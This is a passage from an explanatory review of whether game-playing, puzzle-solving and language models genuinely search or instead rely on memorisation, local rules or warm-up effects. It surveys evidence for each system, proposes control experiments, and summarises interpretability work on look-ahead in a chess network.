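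The standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle makes the problem worse because it has only one instance of each size. The solution for eight disks is always the same 255 moves, which a model could have seen. If the puzzle could start and end in any legal arrangement, eight disks would allow 3⁸ = 6,561 starts and as many goals, or about 43 million combinations. Many textbooks also contain programs that solve the puzzle. The correct programs that Lawsen obtained for 15 disks show that the models could produce the right method, but they may have recalled it rather than discovered it.

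Familiarity could also explain why models failed at River Crossing but solved Hanoi puzzles with much longer solutions. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They conclude that a puzzle's difficulty for a language model depends on the examples the model has learned from as well as the computation required. If so, the number of disks or pairs is a poor measure of how far a test goes beyond the training data.

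Good exam results can also come from memorized problems. The models in the study did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better. The most likely reason is that the older problems, or similar ones, were in the training data. Greenblatt found a more direct sign of memorization when Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of the problems in older competition sets without any written reasoning. Its success rate was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, whereas a model that worked out the answers should do worse on harder problems.

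Newly generated problems rule out the simplest form of recall. Greenblatt's arithmetic problems combine six to eight numbers between −99 and 99, which allows far too many problems to memorize. As with Sokoban levels, however, a model could still rely on learned pattern matching, and new problems are not necessarily harder. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses puzzles of graded size because high scores on fixed benchmarks may reflect reasoning, exposure to similar material or a larger token budget. Graded sizes increase difficulty in a controlled way, but they don't show how large the puzzles in the training data were.

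Geiping and colleagues published all the training data for their open model, Huginn, so anyone can search it for the largest example of a given puzzle before claiming that the model has solved larger ones.

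## Other explanations of the same results and how to test them

Researchers have run controls on most of the systems described so far and examined the internal workings of several.

| System | Gain from extra computation | Larger or harder problems | Most useful control | What researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Large in Go, absent or negative in several games | Poor on new mazes | Switching off the search after training | Tree search, written by the developers |
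| Recurrent networks on bit strings | From 25–35% of 40-bit strings to over 90% | From 32 bits to 512 | Feed-forward networks with the same receptive field | In related tasks, a single state carried forward |
| Maze network (DT-Net) | Large on big mazes | From 9 by 9 to 99 by 99 | Loops and open starts | Answers that match dead-end filling, by steps that remain partly unexplained |
| Recurrent networks on chess puzzles | Small | Small, with an apparent ceiling | Feed-forward networks | Little beyond pictures of the output |
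| NeuroSAT | From under 10% to 25% of 200-variable formulas | From 40 variables to 200 | Formulas with clauses that would speed up backtracking | Apparently one assignment, gradually adjusted |
| Sokoban agent | About 5% more medium levels | From four boxes to seven, and some larger boards | Corridors of different lengths | Partial routes that grow, retreat and compete |
| TRM on Sudoku | From 59% to 88% of very hard puzzles | Modest | Difficulty ratings based on backtracking | In the related HRM, one draft and false stable states |
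| Huginn | From 0% to 42% on school maths, but only up to its usual depth | Not measured | A twin model that runs the block once | States that settle, circle or drift, with no sign of candidates |

The bit-string and maze networks, where the evidence for an iterative algorithm is strongest, make the largest jumps to harder problems. MuZero, which certainly searches, gained nothing from extra simulations in several games. If gains from extra computation and success on harder problems tracked search closely, the table would show nearly the opposite pattern.

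### Spreading information and local rules

Distance alone can make extra time useful, because information that moves a few squares per step takes longer to cross a larger board, whatever the network then does with it. The clearest case is the Sokoban agent in Bush and colleagues' corridors. Its whole-board summary probably doesn't remove this delay, because combining the values from all squares loses most of the detail about where things are. A researcher could separate spreading from search by keeping the distance fixed and adding plausible wrong routes. A program that tries routes in turn should then take longer, while spreading should take as long as before.

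Applying a local rule repeatedly also changes the result, and the best-documented case is DT-Net, whose behavior resembles dead-end filling. To distinguish such a rule from search, researchers can test the network on a problem where the two give different answers, such as a maze with a loop, where a search would settle on one route.

A network may be able to solve most levels of some navigation games by repeating a local calculation. Guez and colleagues also trained a value iteration network, whose architecture builds in such a calculation. In a navigation game on a 32 by 32 grid with scattered obstacles, it solved 97% of levels, compared with 99% for the design used in the Sokoban agent. It solved only 56% of levels in Sokoban itself, but this is weak evidence that Sokoban needs search, because a network whose layers mirror a search tree solved only 57%. Both networks were adapted from designs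 made for other tasks, so their low scores are little guide to how the successful agent works.

### Settling, voting and picking the best

The main examples of networks that settle to a stable state are Anil and colleagues' equilibrium models. Two of their tasks require little or no search. In one, a network trained on slightly blurred handwritten digits has to recognize very blurred ones. In the other, a network has to copy the numbers attached to the connections of graphs larger than those it was trained on. On these tasks too, networks with higher alignment scores did better in long runs. A network can therefore benefit from a long run even when the task has no plans to compare.

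A network that searches may also settle into a stable state, so a test has to examine the iterations before it settles. A researcher could look for two competing answers in the early iterations, find the quantity that seems to score them, and raise it for the weaker one. If the network chooses by that score, its choice should switch. The Sokoban agent partly passes such a test, since it chooses the route with stronger arrows even when that route is longer, but arrow strength may not measure how good a route is.

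Averaging several outputs, or picking the best, can raise accuracy without improving the outputs themselves. Suppose a network's answer to a yes-or-no question changes at random from one iteration to the next and is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 11 independent answers would be right 75% of the time. In the known cases, the researchers' code did the voting or picking, as it did with the early recurrent networks, where it picked the most confident iteration, and with the relabelled Sudoku puzzles. Researchers can check for this effect by choosing one iteration in advance and scoring only that one. TRM's gain on Sudoku passes this check. No one has tested whether any of these networks averages its own earlier answers internally.

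### A memory that starts blank

The Sokoban agent starts each level with a blank memory, which its layers rarely received in training because the memory is already in use on every later move. Its first few moves might therefore be poor because the input is unusual, and a few thinking steps would fix that without any planning. Nobody has tested this warm-up explanation directly.

Several findings fit the warm-up explanation. Six thinking steps give most of the benefit, and most of the agent's pacing begins within the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each level out of their probes' training data because the plan was still forming. They also studied a smaller agent with one layer, run once per move. It also solved more levels when given thinking steps, but the levels that required more of them did not have longer solutions. A warm-up would produce that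 result because its length doesn't depend on the level. However, the small agent's plans also improved during the thinking steps, so warm-up is unlikely to be the whole explanation even for that agent.

The larger agent provides better evidence against warm-up. It needed more thinking steps in longer corridors, whereas a warm-up should take the same number of steps whatever the corridor's length. In Bush and colleagues' levels where a wall appeared after the first step, the agent revised its plan over the following steps, when its memory was no longer blank. Guez and colleagues' simpler recurrent network also starts with a blank memory, but it did not improve with extra thinking steps. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a different kind of memory may warm up differently.

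A direct test of the warm-up explanation would have the agent stand still for six steps in front of one level, then switch it to another level and let it move. On medium levels, the agent solves about 77% without thinking steps and 81% with six. If it also solved 81% after looking at the wrong level, warm-up would explain the gain. A result of 77% would suggest that the gain comes from work on the particular level, but not conclusively, because leftover arrows for the wrong boxes could do enough harm to hide a real warm-up benefit. A second version should therefore start the agent from a memory averaged over thousands of levels, which contains no particular plan.

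Two existing experiments come close to testing for warm-up. Anil and colleagues started networks from the final state for a different problem, and the path-independent ones still reached the right answer. A test for warm-up would also have to measure whether this start saved iterations compared with a blank one. Bush and colleagues removed the agent's figure from the board, so that no move could have an effect. In their examples, the network still built chains of arrows from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the plan vanished after many steps. The network evidently works on whatever boxes and targets it sees, but this doesn't show how much a memory already in use helps by itself.

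### How much the two results should change a reader's mind

A calculation with made-up numbers shows what can be concluded when a network both gains from extra computation and extrapolates to harder problems. Suppose that, before seeing any results, a reader gives search a probability of 0.2, another iterative algorithm 0.3 and lookup 0.5. The reader also estimates how likely a network of each kind would be to show both abilities. To apply Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies each explanation's probability by the matching estimate, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

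| Illustrative numbers | Search | Other iterative algorithm | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of both results | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Probability after | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

The results more than double the probability of search, but almost all of that increase comes from nearly ruling out lookup. They are only 1.2 times as likely if the network searches as if it runs another iterative algorithm, so the odds of search against those algorithms rise only from 2:3 to 4:5.

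The chance of both results under search is well below 1 because a network that searches can gain little from extra computation, as MuZero sometimes does. Raising that chance to 0.9 would bring the final probability of search to only 0.53. The 0.02 chance under lookup applies only if researchers have ruled out voting, warm-up and filler tokens, which might let a network gain without running a longer procedure. If that chance were 0.1 instead, the final probability of lookup would be 0.16.

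It would also be a mistake to treat gains from extra computation and success on harder problems as independent evidence and multiply their effects. The recurrent networks often solved larger problems only when they ran for more iterations, so one process probably produced both results.

A test that separates search from iteration would provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a network that searches has a 0.7 chance of passing and one that doesn't has a 0.1 chance. A pass would raise the probability that the network searches from 0.43 to 0.84, and a failure would return it to its starting value of 0.2.

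### Tests aimed at the remaining rival

The most promising test of this kind uses problems of equal size that differ in how many plausible alternatives they contain. For example, the problems could be mazes without loops, in which the correct path is always 10 steps long and each side branch is six squares deep. A solver that follows one route at a time chooses the wrong turning at half the junctions, on average, and takes 12 extra steps going in and out of each wrong branch.

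| Steps needed | No branches | Two branches | Four branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dead-end filling | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Following one route at a time | 10 | 22 | 34 |
| Following all routes at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the time a network needs grows with every added branch, it is probably working through the alternatives one by one. A constant time is harder to interpret, because a network that explored all the routes in parallel and then compared them could also take constant time. This ambiguity matters for the Sokoban agent, which extends several chains of arrows at once.

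None of the studies of these networks varied the alternatives in this controlled way. Guez and colleagues' medium and hard Sokoban levels are the same size as the ordinary ones, but they were selected by an agent's repeated failures, not by a count of alternatives. In Boxworld, another game they used, the player opens boxes with coloured keys that work only once, and a wrong choice can lead to a dead end. Boxworld would suit the test better because a designer could keep the solution at four boxes and add more wrong branches. The closest result so far is that TRM did not fail more often on Sudokus for which a conventional solver needed more guesses.

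Researchers have run the second kind of test, which changes features other than size, most thoroughly on mazes. Mazes with loops and open starts, which Knutson and colleagues tested, revealed far more about DT-Net than larger mazes did. Knutson and colleagues admit that deciding which changes are reasonable to test is partly a philosophical question. A useful rule is to choose changes that would make the candidate algorithms behave differently. By that rule, adding boxes is a poor test for Sokoban. Bush and colleagues' agent formed plans for levels with five or six boxes, but a local rule for connecting boxes to targets and a search over routes would both carry over to such levels.

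A third test compares a network's running time with the step counts of known algorithms. Researchers have compared the Sokoban agent with A*, and TRM with backtracking, and found no clear match in either case. Even a match could be misleading, because in randomly generated mazes the path length, the depth of the side branches and the work of a tree search all tend to grow together. Researchers would need to select mazes in which these quantities don't grow together, then see which one best predicts the iteration at which the network's answer becomes final.

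### Look-ahead in networks that cannot run for longer

All the timing tests require a network that can take extra steps. A network of fixed depth can't gain from extra computation, however it solves the problem, so the absence of a gain doesn't favor any explanation over another. Anyone who treated it as evidence of lookup could miss real look-ahead.

This could easily have happened with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a network with a tree search like AlphaZero's. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. It has 15 layers and chooses a move in one pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller version did not. In every puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves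 again. The network is given only the starting position, so any information about the third move must come from looking ahead.

The researchers found three kinds of evidence for it:

- **Replacing information on one square.** They altered each position slightly, in a way that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller version. They then copied the network's internal numbers for a single square from the altered position into the original run. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the right first move about 6.5-fold, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square reduced the odds only about 1.7-fold.
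- **Cutting one connection.** An attention head is a component that moves information between squares. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that single connection was enough to lower the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.
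- **Reading the future move.** A probe identified the third move's landing square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe managed 15% on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues found strong evidence of look-ahead, but it doesn't establish that the network searches. They followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, and the network had learned from records of an earlier version's tree searches.

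*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the Leela network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and presents evidence that it considers several sequences of moves. Considering several sequences is closer to the narrow definition of search, which also requires the network to evaluate the sequences and choose among them. The look-ahead varies greatly between positions, so a test on ordinary positions might find little of it.

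These findings also complicate the example of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network. That network resembles Leela's in architecture and strength, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also look ahead internally. A network like Leela's cannot run for longer, just as a lookup table cannot, yet it works out future moves within its layers. Fixed depth is therefore no evidence that Ruoss and colleagues' network only matches patterns.

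A network can look ahead and still give a wrong answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead failed or worked normally but was then overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences about moves, can override look-ahead. Someone who scored only the final moves would count such puzzles as evidence against look-ahead.

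Internal tests can also miss a plan that the network uses. When Taufeeque and colleagues directly edited the Sokoban agent's path channels for its own movement, 53% of the edits worked, compared with at most 21% when they used a probe. The probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. A weak result from a probe may therefore reflect a poor probe.

For a network of fixed depth, the nearest substitute for adding thinking steps is to examine the network after each layer. In Leela's network, the probe for the third move mostly became more accurate from layer to layer and was most accurate after layer 12. Taufeeque and colleagues' feed-forward Sokoban network likewise built its plan over its early and middle layers. To combine this method with the test of alternatives, researchers could use chess positions with equally long solutions but different numbers of tempting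 moves. They could then check whether the right move emerges in later layers when there are more tempting moves to reject.
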